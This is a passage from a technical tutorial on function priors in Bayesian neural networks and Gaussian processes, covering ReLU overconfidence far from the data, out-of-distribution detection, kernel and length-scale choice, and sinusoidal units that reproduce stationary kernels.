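probability of class 1 ≈ logistic( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

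The probit approximation replaces the logistic function with a rescaled cumulative Gaussian (the probit function), whose average over a Gaussian can be computed exactly. The variance v shrinks the logit towards zero, which pulls the probability towards one half.

To apply the same example to classification, suppose we observe a logit of about 2 at x = 1, again with noise variance 0.01. Real class labels would give a posterior that is not exactly Gaussian, but the behaviour far from the data depends mainly on how fast m and √v grow.

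| Input x | Probability of class 1, RBF | Probability of class 1, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.9995 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.99999995 |

The RBF prediction returns to one half because its mean logit returns to zero. Under the ReLU prior, both m and √v grow in proportion to x, so their ratio approaches a constant and the probability approaches a limit, here about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ below 1. With a noise variance of 1 instead of 0.01, the limit would be 0.91, still above the model's 0.71 at the observed point.

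The Gaussian units also predict one half at x = 10. Under the RBF prior, the posterior contains functions with very different logits at that input, and their predictions average to one half. Under the Gaussian units, nearly all the functions have a logit close to zero, so the model is confident that the classes are equally likely. Because the averaged probability is the same in both cases, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) recommends measuring how much the sampled functions disagree. The entropy of the averaged prediction, a more common score, also rises for inputs that are merely ambiguous.

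### Why a single ReLU network becomes certain

An ordinary network has a single setting of its weights, so v = 0 and its logit is not shrunk. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that ReLU networks with any number of classes can therefore be highly confident on inputs far from the training data.

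A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and it computes an affine function (a linear map plus a constant) within each one. Because the regions are convex, a ray from the origin can't re-enter a region it has left. So as α grows, the scaled input αx eventually stays in one region, where each class output is a straight line in α. Unless two classes share the same linear part, one output has a larger slope than the rest for almost every direction, and the probability of that class tends to 1.

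The network's confidence approaches 100% quickly. If the gap between the outputs for two classes grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the network is 99.3% confident after 10 units and 99.995% confident after 20. Temperature scaling, a common fix that divides all the outputs by a constant after training, only increases the distance at which the network reaches these confidence levels.

Hein and colleagues contrast this with a radial basis function network, whose class outputs are weighted sums of RBFs centred on the training points. Far from every centre, all the outputs approach zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. By their theorem, if there are ten classes and the absolute differences between any two classes' weights sum to at most 100, every class probability lies between 9% and 11% once the nearest training point is 3.7 length scales away. The posterior mean of a Gaussian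 process with an RBF kernel is also a weighted sum of RBFs centred on the training points, so the same argument applies to it.

In 2018 they called it an important open problem to prove a similar result for a class of neural networks. Their own remedy was to penalise confident predictions on noise images during training.

### What a distribution over the weights changes

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that, for two classes, giving the weights a Gaussian distribution instead of fixed values keeps the confidence far from the data below a bound less than 1. A Gaussian over only the last layer's weights is enough for this result.

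The proof for the last layer is short. Let φ be the list of features that the last layer receives, and let its weights have mean μ and covariance Σ. The mean logit is μᵀφ, which is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖. The variance φᵀΣφ is at least λ‖φ‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. Put both into the probit formula and ‖φ‖ cancels, leaving

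confidence far away ≤ logistic( ‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8) )

In the worked example, the only feature on the positive side is x itself, with μ = 1.98 and λ = 0.0099, and the limit equals the bound. The guarantee can therefore be weak, because it rules out complete certainty but allows a confidence indistinguishable from it. A posterior that is narrow in even one direction makes the bound loose.

The prior affects the confidence through Σ. Kristiadi and colleagues used Laplace approximations, which centre a Gaussian on the trained weights and take its covariance from the curvature of the log posterior there. They show that raising the variance of the weight prior lowers the confidence, down to some limit, and that reducing the variance to zero brings back the overconfident single network. But a large prior variance also reduces confidence on familiar inputs. They chose the variance by balancing high confidence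 on familiar inputs against low confidence on unfamiliar ones, using noise images as the unfamiliar inputs.

In their 2020 experiments, they tested the limit by feeding the networks noise images with every pixel value multiplied by a large factor. With a factor of 100, the average confidence of ordinary networks on four two-class image problems was between 98.8% and 100%. With a last-layer Laplace approximation it fell to between 50.6% and 67.5%, where 50% would be ideal. Average confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from between 94.5% and 99.9% to between 66.7% and 80.7%, although the approximation leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

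The results with ten classes, where the theorem doesn't apply, were mixed. With a factor of 2,000, the last-layer method reduced the confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs to 17.4%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, confidence stayed at 99.9% with the same method, and only a Laplace approximation over all the layers reduced it substantially, to 55.6%. The prior variance had also been chosen using noise images, which favours the method in a test on noise.

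Averaging several separately trained networks doesn't remove the problem either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) extends the analysis to aggregated predictions and proves that the usual uncertainty scores also converge to fixed values as an input feature grows without limit. So once an input is far enough from the data, moving it further away barely changes the score.

### Variance that outgrows the mean

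A prediction can return to one half either because the mean logit returns to zero, as with the RBF kernel, or because the standard deviation grows faster than the mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) uses the second approach.

Their starting point is a line covered with ReLU units. Each unit has a kink at some position c, where it switches on, and then rises with slope 1. Give the units independent random weights and space the kinks evenly from 0 to infinity, ever more densely. The prior variance at x adds up the contributions of all the kinks between 0 and x:

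σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ² x³/3

The variance grows as the cube of the distance because more units become active as the distance increases. In the network without biases, every kink is at zero, so the variance grows only as the square. Making a standard ReLU network infinitely wide doesn't stop the growth, since its arc-cosine kernel also grows quadratically.

Kristiadi and colleagues mirror this kernel to cover negative inputs and average it over the input dimensions. They then add a Gaussian process with the resulting kernel to the output of a trained Bayesian ReLU network. Near the origin, where they assume the data lie after centring and scaling, the extra variance is negligible, so training needs no change. Far away, the mean logit grows like α but its standard deviation grows like α^(3/2), so the logit, after shrinking to account for this uncertainty, decays like 1/√α. They prove that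 the probability of each of the C classes then tends to 1/C.

The guarantee holds only in the limit far from the data, and the cubic kernel is almost flat near the data. To have an effect at moderate distances, the paper also applies the kernel to the network's hidden representations, where an unfamiliar image may lie further from the training images than it does in pixel space. The tests measured the share of unfamiliar images that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. This share fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Adding noise images to the tuning lowered the CIFAR-10 share to 24.2% but made calibration on familiar images slightly worse.

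The method corrects the posterior after training instead of starting from a better weight prior. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) takes a non-Bayesian approach, adding an extra output class designed to dominate the others far from the data.

### How much the limit says about real inputs

All of these theorems concern inputs multiplied by an ever larger factor, which is not how unfamiliar photographs differ from familiar ones. Hein and colleagues point out that image pixels lie between 0 and 1, so their theorem does not apply to images directly.

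Trained networks can make more cautious predictions on such inputs than the theorems suggest. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets and found that predictions moved towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. This constant was usually close to the best guess that ignores the input, which for a classifier is the frequency of each class in the training labels. Models that predicted a mean and a variance also gave larger variances on less familiar inputs.

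Their explanation is that training aligns each layer's weights with the representations of familiar inputs. Unfamiliar inputs align less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate the output. Scaling up an input makes the signal grow instead, which would explain why the theorems and these experiments disagree. The pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. It also differs from reversion to the prior, because the value the predictions return to is determined by the training labels, not chosen in advance. Because the effect is an empirical tendency of trained networks, it can't replace a check of the prior.

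The architecture can determine whether predictions stay bounded far from the training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent until convergence. Their average prediction equals the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with a different kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two inputs respond to small changes in the weights. Without layer normalisation, which rescales the values within a layer, some training sets make a ReLU network's average prediction grow without bound. One layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps this kernel's variance bounded, which also bounds the average prediction.

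In experiments on one-dimensional curves, the predictions of ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of the same networks with one normalisation layer quickly levelled off. But a bounded prediction need not return to the prior mean. In the worked example, the sigmoidal prior has bounded variance, and the covariance between the observation and the function's value far from the data does not fall to zero, so the predictions level off at a value that depends on the data. The theorem also covers only the average prediction, not its uncertainty.

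Plotting functions sampled from the prior over a range much wider than the data is a safer check than reasoning from the shape of the activation function. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a trained GELU network diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU grows linearly on one side and goes to zero on the other.

### Posterior variance as a density estimate

Reversion to the prior matters most to people who want to detect out-of-distribution inputs. If uncertainty is low near the training data and high elsewhere, a threshold on the uncertainty can detect them. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, asked when this reasoning is justified. They count an input as out-of-distribution if it is unlikely under the distribution p(x) that produced the training inputs, or lies outside its range.

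Their argument for the RBF kernel begins by rewriting the posterior variance as

variance at x = k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the weights βᵢ(x) come from the same matrix inverse as before. For an RBF kernel, k(x, x) is a constant and each k(x, xᵢ) is a bump centred on a training input. A kernel density estimate, a standard way of estimating p(x) from a sample, is also a sum of bumps centred on the data. So the epistemic uncertainty is roughly a constant minus p(x). It starts out high everywhere and comes down only where there are data.

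The resemblance to a density estimate is loose, because a density estimate gives every training point the same weight, while βᵢ(x) depends on the other points. It can also be negative, although D'Angelo and Henning state that it can't. With training inputs at 0 and 1, a length scale of 1 and noise variance 0.01, the point at 0 has a weight of −0.35 for a prediction at x = 2. The total reduction in variance is still never negative.

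The variance also saturates. From a prior variance of 1, it falls to 0.0099 after one observation at a point, about 0.001 after ten and about 0.0001 after a hundred. Because it is already close to zero after one observation, the variance separates seen inputs from unseen ones much better than common inputs from rare ones, which is enough for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

This reading doesn't hold for the ReLU kernel, and D'Angelo and Henning give two reasons. The kernel's prior variance depends on the length of the input, and its covariance does not fall with distance. In the worked example, the covariance between the observation at 1 and an input x is x itself, so it rises as x moves away.

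### Exact Gaussian processes and finite networks

They then compared infinite and finite networks on problems small enough to plot. One dataset had 20 points from two Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). They treated the task as regression with noise variance 0.02, so that inference for the Gaussian processes was exact. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for the finite networks, with five parallel chains of 5,000 steps each.

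With the RBF kernel, the uncertainty was low around the two clusters and high elsewhere. A network with cosine activations, whose kernel is close to an RBF kernel, gave nearly the same result. A network of Gaussian bumps did so near the origin, but its uncertainty faded towards the edges of the plot, as expected from the worked example. The infinite ReLU network fitted the data well, but its uncertainty did not follow the shape of the clusters.

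Finite networks of moderate width gave results similar to those of their infinite counterparts, so approximate inference does not cause the poor behaviour of ReLU networks. On a harder dataset of two concentric rings, only the RBF kernel and the network of Gaussian bumps were uncertain in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. The ReLU networks were confident in both places.

The variance of the weight prior also had a large effect. The same network was sampled with its weight variances divided by the width and again with standard Gaussian weights. Both versions fitted a one-dimensional dataset well, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different. A good fit to the data is therefore no evidence that the prior is sensible elsewhere. All these comparisons were made by eye in one or two dimensions, where data can still cover the input space.

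### Images, where the density reading weakens

D'Angelo and Henning ran a high-dimensional test on MNIST, which they split into five tasks of two digits each (0 or 1, 2 or 3, and so on). They fitted exact Gaussian processes to 1,000 training images per task, treating the labels as −1 and 1. The unfamiliar inputs were either the other eight digits or FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. The detection score in the table is the probability that a random unfamiliar image has higher uncertainty than a random test image of the task's two digits, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

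| Kernel | Test accuracy | Detecting other digits | Detecting clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| Error function, one hidden layer | 98.76% | 0.884 | 0.996 |

The RBF kernel was slightly more accurate on the digits but no better at detection. The ReLU kernel did badly in two dimensions, but it matched the best RBF kernel on the other digits, to within the variation between tasks, and did at least as well on clothing. Someone choosing a kernel from two-dimensional plots alone would have missed this.

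The average scores hide some failures. With the ReLU kernel, some digit images from the test set had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain clothing image. A search of planes through the space of images for the point of lowest uncertainty found an image that barely looked like a digit. These cases were picked because they are extreme, and a score of 0.995 on clothing means that such reversals are rare. But they show that an image with low uncertainty under this prior isn't necessarily similar to the training images.

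The RBF kernel also fails because no length scale gives low uncertainty on every genuine test digit and high uncertainty on every unfamiliar image. Some unfamiliar images are closer to a training image, pixel by pixel, than some genuine test digits are, so a length scale long enough to cover all the genuine digits also covers some unfamiliar images.

D'Angelo and Henning expect the density reading to get worse in high dimensions, since 1,000 points can't cover a space of 784 pixels. Distances also become less informative. Two points drawn uniformly from a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are typically 11.4 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so almost every pair is about equally far apart. With a length scale of 1 their correlation is practically zero, and with a length scale of 10 it's about 0.5 for almost every pair. Real images are far from uniform, which is why the scores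 in the table are well above guessing.

### Why Bayesian inference alone does not detect unfamiliar inputs

The paper's more general claim doesn't depend on any kernel. If a model allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input, a modest amount of data from a small region is enough to establish that g is right. The posterior then has no epistemic uncertainty at any input, and this is correct inference given the model. Functions drawn from the posterior can disagree at an unfamiliar input only if the prior includes functions that agree on the training data and differ at that input.

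High uncertainty far from the data is thus an assumption the modeller makes, and it can conflict with other knowledge. A prior restricted to periodic functions predicts better on periodic data and is rightly confident far outside the training range, so its uncertainty is useless for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that detection scores can't measure how well an approximate inference method works unless one knows the exact posterior would do well on the same test.

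They also propose a check that doesn't require collecting unfamiliar examples. They sample inputs from regions where the uncertainty is low and see whether the samples look like the training data. With two-dimensional inputs, the RBF kernel passes this check. On the digit images, neither the RBF nor the ReLU kernel does.

Bayesian networks can still detect out-of-distribution inputs well in practice. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on 5,000 or fewer images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found that Bayesian detection scores outperformed the corresponding scores from ordinary networks. With so few images, the posterior still contains many functions that disagree, and averaging over them helps. But outperforming a single network doesn't show that the uncertainty follows the input distribution,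 the property D'Angelo and Henning found missing.

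## Choosing the kernel and its length scale

Someone designing a function prior chooses a kernel family and the numerical settings within it, above all the length scale. The family determines how smooth the sampled functions are and how they continue beyond the data. *The Kernel Cookbook*, a web guide, attributes almost all of a Gaussian process's ability to generalise to the choice of family.

### What each kernel family assumes

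The Matérn family is the main alternative to the RBF kernel. It is also stationary, but a parameter ν controls the smoothness. With r for the distance between the inputs, the two members below cover much of its range:

ν = 1/2: k = s² exp(−r/ℓ)

ν = 5/2: k = s² (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/3ℓ²) exp(−√5 r/ℓ)

As ν goes to infinity, the Matérn kernel becomes the RBF kernel. The periodic kernel, for a single input and a period p, is

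k = s² exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x')/p) / ℓ²)

Under a periodic kernel, function values at inputs any whole number of periods apart have correlation 1. The arc-cosine kernel, which arises from wide ReLU networks, is not stationary. Its value stays the same when both inputs are rotated about the origin but changes when both are shifted by the same amount.

| Kernel | Sampled functions | Far from the data | Sign of a bad choice |
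|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | Infinitely differentiable | Return to the prior | Observations fall outside narrow error bars, or the fitted length scale is very short |
| Matérn | Differentiable about ν times | Return to the prior | Error bars are much wider than the errors on smooth data |
| Periodic | Repeat exactly | Repeat the same pattern forever | Confident errors a few periods away, if the real pattern drifts |
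| Arc-cosine (one hidden layer, with biases) | Continuous slope, but no second derivative | Continue as nearly straight lines | Predictions leave the plausible range |

Many of these failures show up on held-out data. If the kernel suits the data, about 95% of held-out observations should lie within two predictive standard deviations of the mean. This check covers only the region the held-out data come from, so it can't detect a wrong assumption about extrapolation.

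Sums and products of kernels are also kernels. A sum describes a function made of independent parts, such as a seasonal cycle plus a slow trend. A product of a periodic and an RBF kernel describes a cycle whose shape drifts. If the RBF factor has a length scale of five periods, the correlation between points at the same phase of the cycle is 0.98 after one period, 0.61 after five and 0.01 after fifteen. The model's predictions therefore continue the cycle for a while beyond the data and then return to the prior. Each added part adds settings to estimate, and *The Kernel Cookbook* warns that cross-validation handles many settings badly.

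### Are RBF functions too smooth?

Functions drawn from an RBF prior are analytic, meaning that their Taylor series converge (Pramanick and Karvonen, 2026, *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*). The exact values of an analytic function of one variable on any short interval determine it everywhere. Under an RBF prior, a perfect record of one second of temperature would therefore determine the temperature for all time. The main objection to the RBF kernel is that few people believe this about a physical process. The Matérn kernel avoids the problem because its functions have only a limited number of derivatives.

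The extra smoothness makes error bars narrower. The table gives the posterior standard deviation halfway between two observations, for a prior variance of 1.

| Kernel | Exact observations, ℓ apart | Exact observations, ℓ/2 apart | Noise variance 0.1, ℓ/2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.17 | 0.044 | 0.23 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

With exact observations half a length scale apart, the error bar under the RBF kernel is less than half as wide as under the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2. If the true function is rougher than the RBF prior allows, the RBF error bar is too narrow. Noise in the observations nearly removes the difference between these two kernels, so this problem matters most for precise data, such as the output of a computer simulation. A Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 is a sensible default for such data.

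Neither kernel handles a function that is flat in one region and jagged in another. Because both are stationary, they need a length scale short enough for the jagged region, and this widens the error bars in the flat region too.

### Setting the length scale and variance from the data

The usual way to set the length scale, the variance and the noise is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior gives to the observed outputs. For a Gaussian process with mean zero, its logarithm has a closed form:

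log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (n/2) log 2π

In the lecture slides *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, Rasmussen (2022) interprets the first term as data fit and the second as a complexity penalty. The determinant measures the volume of outputs over which the prior spreads its probability. A prior with a short length scale allows many different outputs, so it gives a low probability to each.

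Two observations are enough to show how the terms trade off. Suppose the inputs are 1 apart, s² = 1 and σ² = 0.1, and the outputs are either similar (1 and 0.8) or opposite in sign (1 and −0.8). The totals in the table include the constant third term, −1.84.

| Length scale | Complexity term | Fit, similar outputs | Total, similar | Fit, opposite outputs | Total, opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
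| 0.3 | −0.10 | −0.74 | −2.68 | −0.75 | −2.68 |
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.49 | −2.25 | −1.65 | −3.40 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −0.46 | −1.72 | −5.26 | −6.52 |

With a length scale of 0.3, the two outputs are nearly independent under the prior, so the score is the same whether or not they are similar. A length scale of 3 implies that the outputs should be similar, so the score rises if they are and drops sharply if they are not.

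For the similar outputs, the marginal likelihood keeps rising as ℓ grows and is highest at an infinite length scale, where every function in the prior is constant. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.22 at every input, even far from the two observations, so the predictions no longer revert to the prior. The uncertainty is this low everywhere although the only evidence is two similar outputs at neighbouring inputs.

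More data do not always fix this. Pramanick and Karvonen study exact observations of one fixed function on an interval. If the function is bandlimited, meaning that it contains no frequencies above some cut-off, the length scale that maximises the marginal likelihood grows to infinity with the number of observations n, at least in proportion to √(log n). This lower bound only doubles between 10 and 10,000 observations.

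When there is no noise, the marginal likelihood is highest at variance s² = yᵀK⁻¹y/n, where K is the kernel matrix computed with s = 1. This estimate is an average squared output after allowing for correlation.

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) notes that the marginal likelihood is also equivalent to cross-validation over every possible choice of held-out points, scored by log predictive probability. This includes splits with almost no training data, where the predictions come mostly from the prior, so the marginal likelihood can be higher for a model that predicts worse once trained on all the data. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) warns that maximising the marginal likelihood can cause both overfitting and underfitting, and that its complexity penalty does not make it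 safe to search over ever more flexible kernels.

### Priors on the length scale

A prior on the length scale protects against extreme estimates. For inputs rescaled to a range of 1, *Bayes Factor Testing of Linear and Nonlinear Effects* (2026) uses an inverse-gamma distribution with shape 3 and scale 0.8. Its median is 0.3, with about 1% of its probability below 0.1 and 5% above 1. Length scales far below the spacing of the inputs let the function pass through every observation and revert to the prior in between. Length scales far above 1 give nearly constant functions, and increasing them further barely changes the fit. The prior also helps because raising the length scale and the variance together can fit the data about equally well, which leaves both only weakly identified.

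One can then maximise the marginal likelihood times the prior, which gives a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, or average predictions over all plausible settings. Averaging lets uncertainty about the length scale widen the error bars. In the example with two similar outputs, short length scales would still contribute to the predictions, which would restore uncertainty far from the data. *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) recommends averaging because optimised settings can overfit, and it uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the settings. Overfitting is a greater risk for kernels built on neural networks, which have many more parameters to fit.

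### Why the length scale should grow with the input dimension

A length scale that works for one-dimensional inputs can be useless for inputs with several hundred dimensions. For two points drawn independently and uniformly from the unit cube in d dimensions, each coordinate has variance 1/12, so the squared difference in each coordinate averages 2 × 1/12 = 1/6, and the mean squared distance is d/6. At that squared distance, the RBF correlation is exp(−d/(12ℓ²)).

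| Inputs d | Mean squared distance | Correlation with ℓ = 1 | Length scale for a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.43 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 17 | 0.0002 | 3.5 |
| 784 | 131 | 4 × 10⁻²⁹ | 9.7 |

At d = 784 and ℓ = 1, the correlation is about e^(−65). The kernel matrix is then practically the identity, and a new point has almost no correlation with any training point, even if it comes from the same distribution. The posterior at new points is therefore essentially the prior, so the uncertainty is the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

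Setting ℓ = a√d fixes this, because d cancels and the typical correlation becomes exp(−1/(12a²)) in any number of dimensions. The usual weight prior for a ReLU network similarly divides the variance of the incoming weights by the number of inputs.

Real data are rarely uniform, so the nominal dimension can be a poor guide to ℓ. In D'Angelo and Henning's test on 784-pixel digits, even an RBF kernel with ℓ = 1 was accurate, since images of the same digit lie much closer together than random points. It is safer to base ℓ on distances in the data. The median heuristic, which *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* (2026) describes as common, sets ℓ in proportion to a typical distance, often the median between pairs of points. *Scalable Derivative Gaussian Processes via Exact Gradient Reduction* (2026) chooses ℓ to keep the correlation at the median distance fixed,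 so that experiments in different dimensions use comparably smooth priors. In the grids used in *Don't Get Your Kroneckers in a Twist* (2026), any two points differ in only a few coordinates, and the effective dimension is the number of coordinates that differ.

### Length-scale priors in high dimensions

Much of the recent work on this problem comes from Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best input to an expensive function by fitting a Gaussian process to the evaluations so far. Until recently many researchers thought that it failed beyond about 20 inputs. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, blamed the length scale. With ℓ = 0.5 and 24 inputs, their RBF model treated even 5,000 evenly spread points as practically independent. They proposed the prior

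log ℓ ~ Normal(√2 + ½ log d, 3)

where 3 is the variance. The term ½ log d multiplies every length scale by √d. The most probable length scale is about 0.2√d, which is 0.5 for 6 inputs and 5.7 for 784. The prior is broad, since one standard deviation is a factor of 5.7 in either direction, so the data can still move the estimate a long way. They also fixed s² at 1 after standardising the outputs, because the search tends to collect highly correlated points, which drive the estimated variance down. With these changes, standard Bayesian optimisation was first or second on nearly all of their high-dimensional tasks, the largest of which had 6,392 inputs.

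Part of the earlier failure was numerical. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that when all correlations are tiny, the gradient of the marginal likelihood with respect to ℓ is also tiny, so the optimiser stays at its starting value. When ℓ started at 0.5, fitting failed at 200 or more input dimensions with the RBF kernel and at 400 or more with the Matérn kernel, and the failed models predicted no better than a constant. Starting at √d largely removed the problem. The Matérn kernel had beaten the RBF kernel by a wide margin in these benchmarks, but much of the gap closed once the RBF fit started from a sensible length scale. The Matérn kernel's advantage in high dimensions is therefore weak evidence that the true functions are rough.

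A length-scale prior can also hide a lack of information. Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, drew a function with 1,000 inputs from a Gaussian process with ℓ = 0.5. The MAP estimate of ℓ was the most probable value under the prior with one observation, and a compromise between the prior and the true value with ten. They found that maximising the marginal likelihood without a prior also gives excellent optimisation results if the starting length scale is long enough. They attribute success at around 1,000 inputs to searching near the best points found so far, not to an accurate model. Good optimisation results are therefore poor evidence that the error bars are right.

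A more direct test measures the predictions themselves. Many models give each input its own length scale, so that irrelevant inputs can have very long ones. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, compared this with a single shared length scale on functions whose true length scales differed between inputs. The shared version was the wrong model for these functions, yet it had a lower (better) negative log predictive density at every dimension and training size they tried. The gap generally narrowed with more data. When they optimised functions drawn from a Gaussian process, separate length scales did better only when the true ones differed extremely, by up to a factor of 199. Results on real-world tasks were more mixed, with the shared version clearly better on some and separate length scales slightly better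 on one with 388 inputs.

Tang and colleagues explain why a separate length scale for each input is hard to learn. The marginal likelihood depends on the length scales only through the weighted distances between pairs of training points. Ten points have 45 pairs, so with more than 45 inputs, some changes to the length scales leave the likelihood unchanged but still alter the predictions at new points. Any preference between these settings comes from the prior, and the training data can't correct it.

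Scaling by √d also has a drawback, because distances in high dimensions vary little. With ℓ = 9.7, about 95% of pairs of uniform points in 784 dimensions have correlations between 0.47 and 0.53. The exponential is almost a straight line over this range, so the RBF prior puts most of its probability on nearly linear functions. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, point out that growing ℓ faster than √d would leave only constant functions. They instead mapped the inputs onto a sphere and used linear kernels, which matched the best methods on tasks with 60 to 6,000 inputs. This suggests that a few thousand observations in a space this large can support little more than a linear model. Papenmeier and colleagues show that a global model is impossible for a function that varies quickly, since it needs a short length scale.

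### Generalisation against caution

The kernel that predicts best can be a poor choice for flagging unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning tested this by comparing an RBF kernel with a periodic one on 35 noisy observations of a sine wave, spread over about two periods.

| | RBF kernel | Periodic kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Log marginal likelihood | −27.6 | −23.5 |
| Mean squared test error | 0.029 | 0.014 |
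| Uncertainty outside the training range | Rises to the prior level | Stays low |

The data were about 58 times as probable under the periodic prior, a gap of 4.1 in log marginal likelihood. The test errors are weaker evidence, since their reported spreads of ±0.016 and ±0.008 overlap. Only the RBF kernel's uncertainty was higher for unfamiliar inputs, because under the periodic kernel every input was in effect a repeat of one in the training data.

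D'Angelo and Henning use a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on the error on new data that holds with high probability, to explain the conflict. The bound is low when the training error is low and the posterior stays close to the prior. A prior restricted to the right kind of function needs little adjustment, which keeps the bound low. High uncertainty away from the data requires a prior spread over many functions, and moving from it to a narrow posterior raises the bound.

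The periodic model's low uncertainty is correct if the function really is periodic. But it doesn't show whether an input resembles the training data. It is also too low if the function is only approximately periodic, because the prior assumes exact periodicity.

A single prior can, to some extent, both extrapolate a pattern and give higher uncertainty far from the data if it allows for deviations from that pattern. One example is the sum of a periodic kernel with variance 0.9 and an RBF kernel with variance 0.1. Once the data have determined the periodic part, the mean far from the data continues the cycle, while the standard deviation rises to √0.1, or about 0.32. If the function is exactly periodic, the model learns it slightly more slowly than it would with a periodic kernel alone.

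The variance of the RBF part can't safely be estimated from the marginal likelihood. On data that look perfectly periodic, the estimate tends to shrink towards zero, which removes the model's uncertainty about whether the pattern continues outside the training range. Only the kernel provides information about behaviour there, so the modeller has to decide how much departure from the pattern is plausible and fix the variance accordingly, or give it a prior that excludes zero.

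## Designing a network whose prior has an RBF or other stationary kernel

After choosing a stationary kernel and its length scale, a modeller needs a weight prior and an activation function that produce that kernel. Sinusoidal units can match any continuous stationary kernel exactly. The kernels of ReLU and sigmoidal units aren't stationary, and a network of Gaussian units has to be far too wide in high dimensions.

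### Sinusoidal units

Take a hidden unit h(x) = √2 sin(w · x + b), where w holds the incoming weights and the bias b is uniform between −π and π. The kernel depends on the average of h(x)h(x') over the prior. By the identity 2 sin A sin B = cos(A − B) − cos(A + B),

h(x) h(x') = cos(w · (x − x')) − cos(w · (x + x') + 2b)

As b runs from −π to π, the angle in the second term goes through two full circles, so this term averages to zero whatever w is. The first term doesn't contain b. If the output weights have total variance s² and the network has no output bias, then

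k(x, x') = s² E[cos(w · (x − x'))]

The kernel depends only on x − x', so the prior is stationary for every distribution of the incoming weights.

If that distribution is symmetric, the expectation is its Fourier transform. By Bochner's theorem, every continuous stationary kernel is the Fourier transform of some non-negative distribution over frequencies. This distribution, called the kernel's spectral density, describes how much of the prior variance lies at each frequency. In their 2021 paper on periodic activations, Meronen and colleagues therefore use the spectral density as the prior on the incoming weights. To get a particular kernel, one computes its spectral density, scales it to integrate to 1, and draws the weights from it.

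For the RBF kernel, the spectral density is Gaussian. If each incoming weight is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation 1/ℓ, then w · (x − x') is Gaussian with variance ‖x − x'‖²/ℓ². The average cosine of a mean-zero Gaussian with variance v is exp(−v/2), so

k(x, x') = s² exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2ℓ²)

The usual weight variance of 1/d for d inputs gives ℓ = √d, which matches the scaling rule for high dimensions. Standard Gaussian weights give ℓ = 1, which is far too short for 784-pixel images.

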